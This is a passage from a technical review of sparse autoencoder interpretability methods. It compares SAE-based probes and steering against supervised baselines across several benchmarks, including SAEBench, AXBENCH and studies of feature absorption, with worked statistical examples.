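Choosing by test score would hide this loss, because the practitioner would keep the baseline and the gain would be zero. A gain calculated that way can never be negative, since adding probes cannot lower the maximum score. Even useless SAE probes would raise the average whenever one beat the baseline by chance. Suppose six SAE probes are exactly as good as one baseline, and each test score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the six will beat the baseline by about 1.27 × 0.02 = 0.025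 on average. Real probes share a test set, so their errors are partly correlated and the effect is smaller.

Adding six methods also makes a misleading validation score more likely, which could put SAEs at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probes had the lower average in every condition.

### Results in five conditions

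| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: balanced classes, up to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight average loss |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
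| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | Altered test texts for eight datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe often worse |

With few labels, the procedure often chose SAE probes, but mainly because of ties. For 4 to 12 labels, the researchers repeatedly trained each method on all but two examples and tested it on those two. Several methods often got a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. With two or three labels, they had to score each method on the same data it was trained on. The few-label results therefore mostly show the effect of using an SAE probe by default, which did not help either.

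With few labels, SAE probes did better than the ordinary probe on some datasets, but a practitioner would have needed more labels to find out which ones, and those labels would also have improved the ordinary probe.

The Gaussian example was more favourable to the unsupervised method because it already had a single good direction. An SAE probe first has to find the right latents among thousands, which is error-prone with few labels. Suppose there are eight labelled texts, four with the concept and four without. A latent that fires at random on half of all texts has a 1 in 128 chance of firing on exactly the four with the concept or exactly the four without. Among 1,000 such latents, about eight will do so by luck.

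When labels are wrong, the validation score becomes unreliable because the validation labels are wrong too. The researchers instead compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents. The SAE probe outperformed logistic regression on many individual datasets but not on average, and it performed poorly when the share of wrong labels was high.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in every condition except shifted test data, and again found no average gain. In the standard condition, the SAE's advantage on a few datasets was clearer than on any dataset with Gemma. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

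The study doesn't show whether better SAEs would change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only a little. In a synthetic experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the true dictionary helped a good deal, which gives some reason for optimism. But real datasets can shift in other ways, and nobody has the true dictionary of a language model.

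### Latents that do not transfer

For the shifted test sets, the researchers translated the texts of three datasets into another language. In three others, they changed the spelling or format of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. For the last two, they used existing, harder versions of tests for grammar and logical entailment.

The "living room" dataset shows how an SAE probe can fail. One latent detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 in French. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. It detected the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, and the English labels could not distinguish the two because they always occurred together.

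The researchers also tested whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant latents. For three shifted datasets, they had one language model describe the eight selected latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but did not help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. The descriptions could also be misleading. For "living room", the latent ranked last seemed to detect laboratory equipment, yet it had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French sentences.

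### When the labels are wrong or measure something else

A latent from the largest SAE beat probes trained on labels in one dataset, but only on a subset of the examples. The dataset was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent fired on sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". Logistic regression also flagged that sentence.

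To estimate the number of wrong labels, the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences. The majority vote disagreed with CoLA's labels on 25% of them. An earlier check by human speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the labels the models rejected may be correct. On the sentences where the vote and CoLA disagreed, the single latent agreed with the vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression on the raw activations.

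However, the three classifiers were about equally accurate across all the sentences when judged by the vote. The latent must therefore have done worse than logistic regression on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly. For example, a detector that is right on 60% of the mislabelled quarter and 80% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.75, the same as CoLA's own labels. So the latent was less affected by CoLA's errors, but it was not a better detector of grammar overall.

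A detector can also match correct labels for the wrong reason. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 while firing mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The logistic regression also responded to punctuation. In three datasets of news topics, a single latent scored about 0.99, apparently because text length predicted the topic. A supervised ceiling near 1 on these datasets therefore does not show that the activations represent news topics.

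### Anthropic's more favourable result

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that classifiers trained on SAE latents could match or slightly beat those trained on raw activations. They describe the work as preliminary. They trained logistic regressions to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones, using an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They also trained their SAEs on extra biology text so that the dictionaries would represent the subject in more detail.

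One set of classifiers used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, a method called max-pooling. On synthetic test prompts, these classifiers did as well as classifiers trained on raw activations, or slightly better. On a dataset of human prompts, the raw-activation classifiers did slightly better in Claude. The largest difference was on a synthetic test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The latent classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifiers.

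Latents also beat raw activations when Bricken and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a decision tree, which classifies a prompt by checking a few numbers one at a time. A single latent can have a clear meaning, whereas a single entry of an activation usually doesn't. But logistic regression did better than either kind of tree, so a decision tree on raw activations would have been too low a ceiling.

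Kantamneni and colleagues argue that weak baselines could also explain the advantage of max-pooled latents. Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled the raw activations, taking each entry's highest value across tokens separately, which can erase a concept. Suppose a concept's strength is the first entry minus the second. One text has two tokens with activations $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, so the concept is present at the first token with strength 3. Another text has $(3, 3)$ and $(0, 0)$, so the concept is absent throughout. Max-pooling gives $(3, 3)$ for both texts, so no classifier can distinguish them. A latent that computes the difference before pooling gives 3 for the first text and 0 for the second.

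A better baseline learns which tokens to use. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an *attention-pooled* probe, which computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(v \cdot a_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot a_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot a_s}},$$

where $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $v$ detects the concept, and $q$ determines how much weight each token gets. In the example, setting both vectors to $(1, -1)$ gives scores of about 2.99 and 0.

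In a random sample of datasets, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6%, but only the SAE probes had access to the whole text in that comparison. When both sides could choose between pooled and last-token probes by validation score, the SAE probes won on 8.7%. The paper says the sample had 60 datasets, but 60 datasets cannot produce these percentages. They match one, nine and four wins out of 46, so some datasets seem to have been left out.

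The same objection applies to other favourable results. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets, but those baselines used only a single token. The study also converted each latent's activation to 1 or 0, which made SAE probes worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

They could not repeat the Anthropic experiment without its dataset, so the features' lead on translated and encoded prompts remains unexplained. By contrast, the "living room" latent failed in French, but a classifier with many latents can still work when one of them fails to transfer. The Anthropic SAE was also trained on a mixture containing 90% biology text, so knowledge of the task influenced its training even without labels. An attention-pooled probe on the raw activations would be a fairer test of the features' lead.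 Bricken and colleagues suggested that such pooling might improve both the probe and the feature classifier.

Another of their results suggests that SAEs lose some useful information. When the latents did worse than raw activations, the researchers closed the gap by adding the prediction of a classifier trained on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The residual alone did about as well as the latents or the full activation, possibly because the sparsity penalty makes each latent's activation too small and leaves some of its direction in the residual.

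### When the ceiling is saturated

If a supervised probe gets a perfect score, no unsupervised method can beat it. Henry ran into this problem in a comparison added to his study in August 2026. It covered 17 concepts in each of six language models, or 102 cases. In each case, he trained a logistic regression on activations from 400 texts and tested it on activations from 100 others. The activations had 2,048 to 2,560 entries.

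With so many more weights than examples, perfect training accuracy would be uninformative. Perfect test scores are more informative, but no other method can beat them. Logistic regression had a test AUROC of 1.0 in 67% of cases, and in each of those cases it correctly ranked all of the roughly 2,500 pairs of positive and negative test texts.

The texts came in pairs on the same topic, one with the concept and one without. To avoid distorting these scores, Henry kept both texts in each pair in the same part of the data. Otherwise the probe could have been trained on one text and tested on a very similar one.

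Henry compared logistic regression with difference of means, which he calls "unsupervised" because it does not train a classifier. But computing it requires knowing which texts contain the concept, so both extractors are supervised. Difference of means averaged 0.965 and logistic regression 0.998, and Henry concludes that difference of means recovers about 97% of logistic regression's performance. With chance as the floor, the recovery score is (0.965 − 0.5)/(0.998 − 0.5), or 93%. Neither figure measures how much an SAE would recover.

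The averages also combine two very different groups of cases. In the 54 cases where difference of means scored at least 0.99, logistic regression added only 0.002, or about five more correctly ranked pairs out of 2,500. In the 22 cases where difference of means scored below 0.95, logistic regression added 0.119. The size of the difference is therefore more useful than a count of wins, which would treat both groups alike.

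Another of Henry's comparisons comes closer to removing the labels. It looks at the difference $d_i$ between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction $u$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\sum_i (u \cdot d_i)^2.$$

Swapping the two texts in a pair reverses $d_i$ but leaves the square unchanged. The method therefore needs to know which texts form a pair, but it needs to know which of them contains the concept only to decide which end of the direction means "present". Henry tested it with 10 to 200 training pairs, since both methods were close to their maximum with the full data. It scored only 0.007 below difference of means at one layer and 0.0045 below at another. However, in the minority of cases where the two methods found clearly different directions, the average gap was 0.139. Creating the pairs is also a substantial form of supervision, so this result does not carry over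 to SAEs trained on ordinary text.

A ceiling below 1 can be hard to interpret too. Deception was the only concept for which logistic regression fell short of a perfect score in all six models, with an average of 0.976. Henry suspects bad labels, because a classifier with more weights than training examples still could not separate the test texts. But having that many weights can make a probe worse on new examples. Human raters judged only about 63% of the deception pairs valid, which seems to support his explanation, but they rated the causation pairs about the same, and logistic regression had no trouble with those. Training on more pairs of the same quality would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the score should rise if the probe had too few examples for its number of weights and stay flat if the problem is in the labels or the activations.

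## How much of the gap comes from choosing the wrong feature?

An SAE may contain a better latent for a concept than the one tested, so a latent that scores far below a probe does not prove that the SAE missed the concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this choice by selecting SAE latents in two ways and comparing them with supervised detectors on hundreds of concepts. One selection method recovered less than half of the supervised detectors' performance, and the other recovered nearly all of it.

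### Five hundred concepts from an SAE's own descriptions

The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with automatically written descriptions, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". Wu and colleagues collected descriptions for Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. They sampled 500 per layer from layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

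Each concept had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positive texts by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into its answers. The negative texts were the Gemma model's answers to other instructions. The test set had about 72 other texts, including *hard negatives*, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense, such as "bank" in "river bank" when the concept is banking.

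The first way to choose a latent is to trust the description and test the latent it was written for. The second is to use the labels. The researchers computed the AUROC of every latent on the 144 training texts and kept the best one, which is called the label-selected latent. The table gives mean AUROCs over all concepts and places, with recovery scores that use chance as the floor and difference of means as the ceiling.

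| Detector | What it uses the labels for | AUROC | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Computing a direction | 0.942 | 100% |
| Linear probe | Fitting weights | 0.940 | 100% |
| Label-selected latent | Choosing a latent | 0.917 | 94% |
| Bag of words | Fitting weights on word counts | 0.914 | 94% |
| Latent named by its description | Nothing | 0.695 | 44% |

The two SAE figures are

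$$\frac{0.695 - 0.5}{0.942 - 0.5} = \frac{0.195}{0.442} = 0.44 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.917 - 0.5}{0.942 - 0.5} = \frac{0.417}{0.442} = 0.94.$$

Choosing latents by label therefore closed 0.222 of the original 0.247 gap, or 90%. Across the four places, recovery ranged from 29% to 57% for the described latents and from 92% to 97% for the label-selected ones.

Wu and colleagues trained one of their supervised methods on ten of the concepts with 6 to 144 texts, and they report that its performance levelled off as the number of texts increased. More labels therefore seem unlikely to raise the ceiling much, although 144 labels were far too few in the Gaussian example.

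The score of 0.695 depends on both the latent and its description. Even a latent that detects its real concept perfectly will do badly if its description names a different one, because the test texts are written to match the description. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result, and add that the descriptions tend to be about particular words and to miss more abstract concepts.

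### What the bag of words shows

The bag-of-words detector never sees an activation. It counts the words in a text and feeds the counts to a logistic regression, yet it scores only 0.003 below the label-selected latents. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B it scores above them. If its score replaces chance as the floor, the recovery of the label-selected latents drops from 94% to

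$$\frac{0.917 - 0.914}{0.942 - 0.914} = 0.11.$$

This second figure is too harsh to take literally, because a latent that represents a concept properly could still score no higher than the bag of words if the concept is easy to spot from words. But the benchmark cannot distinguish such a latent from one that merely responds to a few telltale words. Difference of means itself scores only 0.028 above the bag of words, which leaves little room to show that a detector uses anything deeper than word counts.

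The way the researchers made the texts may also help the word counter. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so the two groups may also differ in style. A latent that responded to GPT's style would score very well on the training texts for every concept, but worse on the test set, because GPT also wrote the hard negatives.

The origin of the concepts favours the SAEs in another way. Every concept on the list came from a language model's interpretation of a latent in that SAE. An independent list, such as one taken from a medical textbook, would probably include concepts for which the SAE has no latent, and choosing by label could not help with those. The 94% is therefore an estimate for concepts that an SAE appears to have learned.

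### Is a label-selected latent still unsupervised?

Training an SAE requires no labels, but using labels to search its dictionary for a detector is a supervised method. This search has far fewer options than a linear probe, because choosing one of 16,384 latents is equivalent to making 14 yes-or-no decisions.

A high score for a label-selected latent is evidence that the dictionary contains a good detector of the concept, but not that someone without labels would have found it. A researcher exploring a model for unexpected concepts has only the latents and their descriptions, so 44% is the more relevant figure for that researcher. Someone with 144 labels can use them to compute a difference of means, which scored higher and didn't require an SAE.

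### The best of 16,384 useless latents

Searching through thousands of latents also creates a statistical problem. Suppose that none of an SAE's 16,384 latents has anything to do with a concept. On a set of $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative texts, each latent's AUROC will be near 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

if there are no ties. With 72 texts of each kind this is 0.048. The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.98 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best useless latent will score about 0.5 + 3.98 × 0.048 = 0.69. By coincidence, that is almost exactly what the described latents scored.

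| Texts of each kind | Standard deviation of one AUROC | Best of 16,384, same texts | That latent on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.069 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 72 | 0.048 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Real latents are inactive on most texts, which produces many ties, and some activate together. Both facts reduce the inflation but don't eliminate it.

The remedy is to choose the latent on one set of texts and score it on another, as Wu and colleagues did. Their 0.917 is therefore free of this inflation and may even be too low. Let $s_i$ be the score that latent $i$ would get on unlimited test data, and $\hat{s}_i$ its score on a finite test set. If $j$ is the latent chosen on separate training data, then

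$$\mathbb{E}[s_j] \;\le\; \max_i s_i \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat{s}_i\big].$$

The first inequality holds because the chosen latent can't be better than the best one, and a small training set will sometimes lead to the wrong choice. The second holds because the maximum of noisy scores is, on average, at least as large as the best true score. Scoring the chosen latent on fresh data therefore gives a conservative estimate of how good the dictionary's best latent is, while reusing the selection data gives an inflated one.

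The number of candidates grows further if the threshold is also chosen. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, tries nine thresholds for every latent and keeps the one with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between yes-or-no predictions and labels. For an SAE with about 65,000 latents, this gives about 590,000 candidate detectors, though the nine versions of each latent overlap heavily.

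Testing on new texts does not rule out every kind of luck. Korznikov and colleagues' random encoders scored well above chance on new data too, so it would be useful to add AUROCs from a random dictionary to the *AXBENCH* results.

### When one concept has several latents

Even a perfect search for the best single latent will fall short if the SAE has split the concept across several latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using a simple concept, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts in the form "tartan has the first letter: T" and took the activation at the word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters and compared it with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Choosing latents by their accuracy on the labels gave similar results.

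None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall in SAEs with few latents active at once, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

Some of the shortfall comes from *feature splitting*. In one SAE, the letter L had two latents, one for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for those starting with a capital. Each had a clear meaning but was a poor detector of the letter L on its own, while the two together detected it adequately. This split is hard to call a mistake, since a researcher could just as well have labelled capital and lowercase letters separately.

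*Feature absorption* is harder to spot. In another SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

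To test whether the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. For "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before repeating the test. The information about the first letter was in the latent for "short", and someone relying on the latent for S would not have known that it was missing from that latent.

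### Why the loss favours absorption

A short calculation shows why an SAE would learn this. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. The network's activation is $f_1 + f_2$ for "short" and $f_1$ for other words with S. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with encoder directions $e_1, e_2$ and decoder directions $d_1, d_2$:

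$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

The number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). For an ordinary S word, the latents' coefficients are 1 and 0. For "short" they are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, so only the sparsity penalty can decide between them. Suppose 20% of inputs are ordinary S words and 5% are "short". The average sum of the coefficients is

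$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta),$$

which falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The training objective therefore prefers the S latent to be silent on "short".

The conclusion also holds when all decoder directions are kept at length 1, as they usually are in SAEs. This restriction matters because $d_2$ gets longer as $\delta$ grows, and a longer decoder direction allows smaller coefficients. With the length fixed, full absorption requires a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$ for "short", and the average becomes 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, which is still below 0.30.

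Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE with four latents on four synthetic features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could fire only together with another, at the same frequencies as in the calculation, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. A linear probe for $f_1$ would detect every S word, but the S latent misses a fifth of them. Choosing a different single latent could not close this gap.

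The synthetic experiments also produced *partial absorption*. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent sometimes fired weakly instead of switching off. In one example, the latent's coefficient was 1.00 when the general feature was present alone, but 0.22 when the specific feature was also present.

### Telling splitting from absorption

One can measure how many latents a concept needs with a *k-sparse probe*, a linear classifier limited to $k$ latents. Chanin and colleagues increase $k$ one step at a time and count a new latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

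An invented example shows why this rule catches splitting but not absorption. Suppose that no latent fires wrongly and that, of 100 words with L, one latent catches the 60 that are lowercase and another catches the 40 that are capitalised. The lowercase latent alone has a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75, and adding the other raises F1 to 1. Now suppose that, of 100 words with S, the main latent catches 80 and each of the other 20 has its own latent.

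| Latents allowed | F1 for L (split) | F1 for S (absorbed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.895 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.919 |
| 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each additional word latent improves the S detector by less than 0.01, so the rule keeps only the main latent. The remaining misses may be cases of absorption.

Chanin and colleagues then look at the words the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents activate. They count a word as a case of absorption if one latent has a much larger effect on the model's spelling than any other and also points slightly in the probe's direction. The *absorption rate* is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once.

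The measure is conservative because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then attention has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activation at the word itself no longer affects the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure for *SAEBench*, whose eight tests they ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Instead of asking which latents affect the output, they ask how much each contributes along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute $M$ in total and the absorbing latents contribute $A$, the score for a word is

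$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}.$$

For "short", $M$ is 0 and the score is 1. If the main latent fires weakly and contributes 0.9 while others contribute 2.1, the score is 0.70, so partial absorption now counts. A word scores 0 if the main latents account for all of the probe's direction. The test works at any layer because it doesn't depend on the model's answer.

The result depends on which latents count as absorbing. Under the settings listed by Karvonen and colleagues, any latent with a positive contribution, however small, counts. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new SAE design, describes stricter settings, in which an absorbing latent must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe, and the absorbing latents must together account for at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe.

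Suppose that component is 3.0, the main latent contributes 2.0, and 40 unrelated latents contribute 0.02 each because their directions overlap slightly with the probe's. With the first settings, $A$ is 0.8 and the score is 0.8/2.8 = 0.29. With the second, the score is 0. Superposition makes small overlaps unavoidable, so the permissive first settings probably count some ordinary interference as absorption. Absorption scores from different papers are comparable only if the settings match.

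Wider dictionaries had more absorption by this measure too. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which got only slightly worse with size and had the best absorption scores overall. That fits the explanation above, since its smaller groups of latents have to reconstruct activations without using the more specific ones.

### How many latents to allow

The sparse-probing test in *SAEBench* has 35 tasks, each with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. The researchers average each latent's activation over each text. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they then fit a logistic regression to the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative texts, but they use a $k$ of only 1, 2 or 5.

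This selection rule is fast but can miss the best latent. Suppose one latent fires with strength 10 on 30% of the positive texts and never on the negatives, while another fires with strength 1 on every positive text and never on the negatives. The difference in average activation between positive and negative texts is 3 for the first latent and 1 for the second, so the rule ranks the first higher even though the second is a perfect detector. The rule also scores each latent separately, so five chosen latents may all fire on the same texts. A low score at a small $k$ can therefore be partly due to poor selection.

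Chanin ran this test and the later version with 113 datasets on the same Gemma Scope SAE, repeating each five times with different random seeds:

| Test | Accuracy with 1 latent | Accuracy with 5 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 tasks | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.800 |

In the first test, allowing four more latents adds 0.13. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer using entries of the raw activation instead of latents. The gain in the second test is smaller, at 0.037, but the two tests use different datasets and fitting methods, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

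Scores in the 35-task test are also less stable with a single latent. Chanin calculates that the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.035 with one latent, but only 0.012 with five, for the difference to be reliable. A likely reason is that a new sample of texts can change which latent ranks first, and with only one allowed, there are no other latents to make up for a bad choice.

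Even the ranking of SAEs can depend on $k$. Among four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, the rankings at $k = 1$ and $k = 10$ had a correlation of −0.4. Four SAEs are too few to show that the ranking really reverses, and the SAE that ranked first at $k = 1$ changed every time Chanin retrained them. But a paper that reports only one value of $k$ could easily present such noise as progress.

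A larger $k$ is not necessarily fairer. In the test that removes gender information from a classifier of professions, the same SAE scored 0.174 when the researchers deleted 10 latents and 0.351 when they deleted 500. But with 500 deletions, the score fell as Chanin trained SAEs for longer, and on synthetic data, SAEs that matched the true features better scored lower. He advises against using the test at all.

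For sparse probing, a larger $k$ also makes the linear probe less reliable as a ceiling, because a classifier that combines several latents can outperform it. Karvonen and colleagues focus on $k = 1$ because a concept with its own latent is easiest for people to work with. But at $k = 1$, a concept that the SAE has split into two clear latents gets a low score, even though a person who looked at both would easily recognise it.

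## Does a ceiling for detecting a concept hold for changing behaviour?

Under the conditions given earlier, a probe's score limits how well a latent can detect a concept, but not how well it can change what a model writes. When Wu and colleagues used their detectors for steering, the ranking changed. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, scored only 0.098 for steering on a scale from 0 to 2. The SAE latents named by their descriptions were much worse detectors but steered better, scoring 0.165.

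### How the steering test works

To steer a model, the researchers add a multiple of a method's direction $w$ to the activations at one layer:

$$a' = a + \alpha w.$$

The model then answers an ordinary instruction that has nothing to do with the concept. A second language model reads the answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept ($c$), for relating to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

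$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that repeats "bridge" for a whole paragraph may get 2 for the concept, but it scores zero overall if it gets nothing for fluency.

If the strength $\alpha$ is too small, the concept doesn't appear, and if it is too large, the model doesn't follow the instruction. The researchers therefore try 14 strengths for each concept, choose the best one on five instructions and score it on five others.

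| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Rank-1 representation finetuning | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent named by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Label-selected latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Choosing latents by label closed most of the gap in detection, but here it made the SAE slightly worse.

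An unsteered answer will rarely mention the concept, so zero is a reasonable floor for the steering score. With that floor, the described latents recover 168% of the score for the probe, 69% for difference of means, 30% for rank-1 finetuning and 18% for prompting. Prompting is a useful practical comparison but a poor ceiling for an SAE, because a prompt changes activations at every layer, while steering with an SAE adds one vector at one layer.

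Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1) is a closer match because it also produces a single vector, $w$, for the same layer. Its training combines detection and steering. It scores each token's activation $a$ by $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot a)$, adds $w$ to the activations with a strength set by the highest scores, and adjusts $w$ to make texts containing the concept more probable. A penalty keeps the remaining scores low.

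However, training a vector for steering does not guarantee that it will steer well. The supervised steering vector, which is trained only to make such texts more probable, came last. Wu and colleagues constrained the length of the other vectors but not this one, so the strengths they tried may not have suited it.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

A probe's accuracy depends on how $w \cdot a$ differs between inputs with and without the concept. The effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the change. If $L$ is the log-probability of some output, a small push changes it by about

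$$\Delta L \approx \alpha\, w \cdot \nabla L(a).$$

Training a probe doesn't use the gradient $\nabla L$, so a probe can detect a concept perfectly and still point in a direction that later layers don't use.

A direction that separates the classes well may also disturb other properties of the text. Suppose the concept has strength $c$ along $(1, 0)$ and formality has strength $n$ along $(1, 1)$:

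$$a = c\,(1, 0) + n\,(1, 1).$$

The direction $(1, -1)$ is a perfect detector, because $(1,-1) \cdot a = c$ and formality cancels out. But

$$(1, -1) = 2\,(1, 0) - (1, 1),$$

so adding this direction adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of formality. If formal and informal texts are equally common with and without the concept, difference of means gives $(1, 0)$, which is a noisier detector but changes only the concept. With hundreds of properties to cancel, a probe's direction could have many such side effects. This would explain why difference of means steers better than the probe although the two detect about equally well, but the benchmark doesn't test the explanation.

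An SAE has an advantage here because each latent uses the encoder's direction for detection and the decoder's for steering, while a probe has to use one vector for both. In the example, the ideal latent would have $(1, -1)$ in the encoder and $(1, 0)$ in the decoder.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

The two SAE scores in the table may understate what SAEs can do, because both methods choose a latent by when it fires. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes choosing latents by what they make the model write instead.

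They first apply the model's output layer directly to a latent's decoder direction, a technique known as the *logit lens*, and list the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. Then they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent strongly. From the list they take the token that now ranks highest in the model's prediction. If its rank is $r$ and its probability is $p$, in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they compute

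$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p.$$

The *output score* is the change in $P$ when the latent is amplified. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on the same list. Neither score requires concept labels.

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". Amplifying a latent in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0 produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair. High input scores are typical of the first half of the network, and high output scores are typical of the last third.

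Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, with and without a minimum output score. The table compares their results with the original ones.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original study | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, original study | 0.322 | 0.158 |
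| ReFT-r1, original study | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, original study | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 20, the filter closed 75% of the remaining gap to ReFT-r1 and 32% of the gap to prompting. At layer 31, it raised the SAE's score above ReFT-r1's but closed only 12% of the gap to prompting. The paper reports that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, a finetuning method that scored 0.602. The figure for ReFT-r1 would be 87%.

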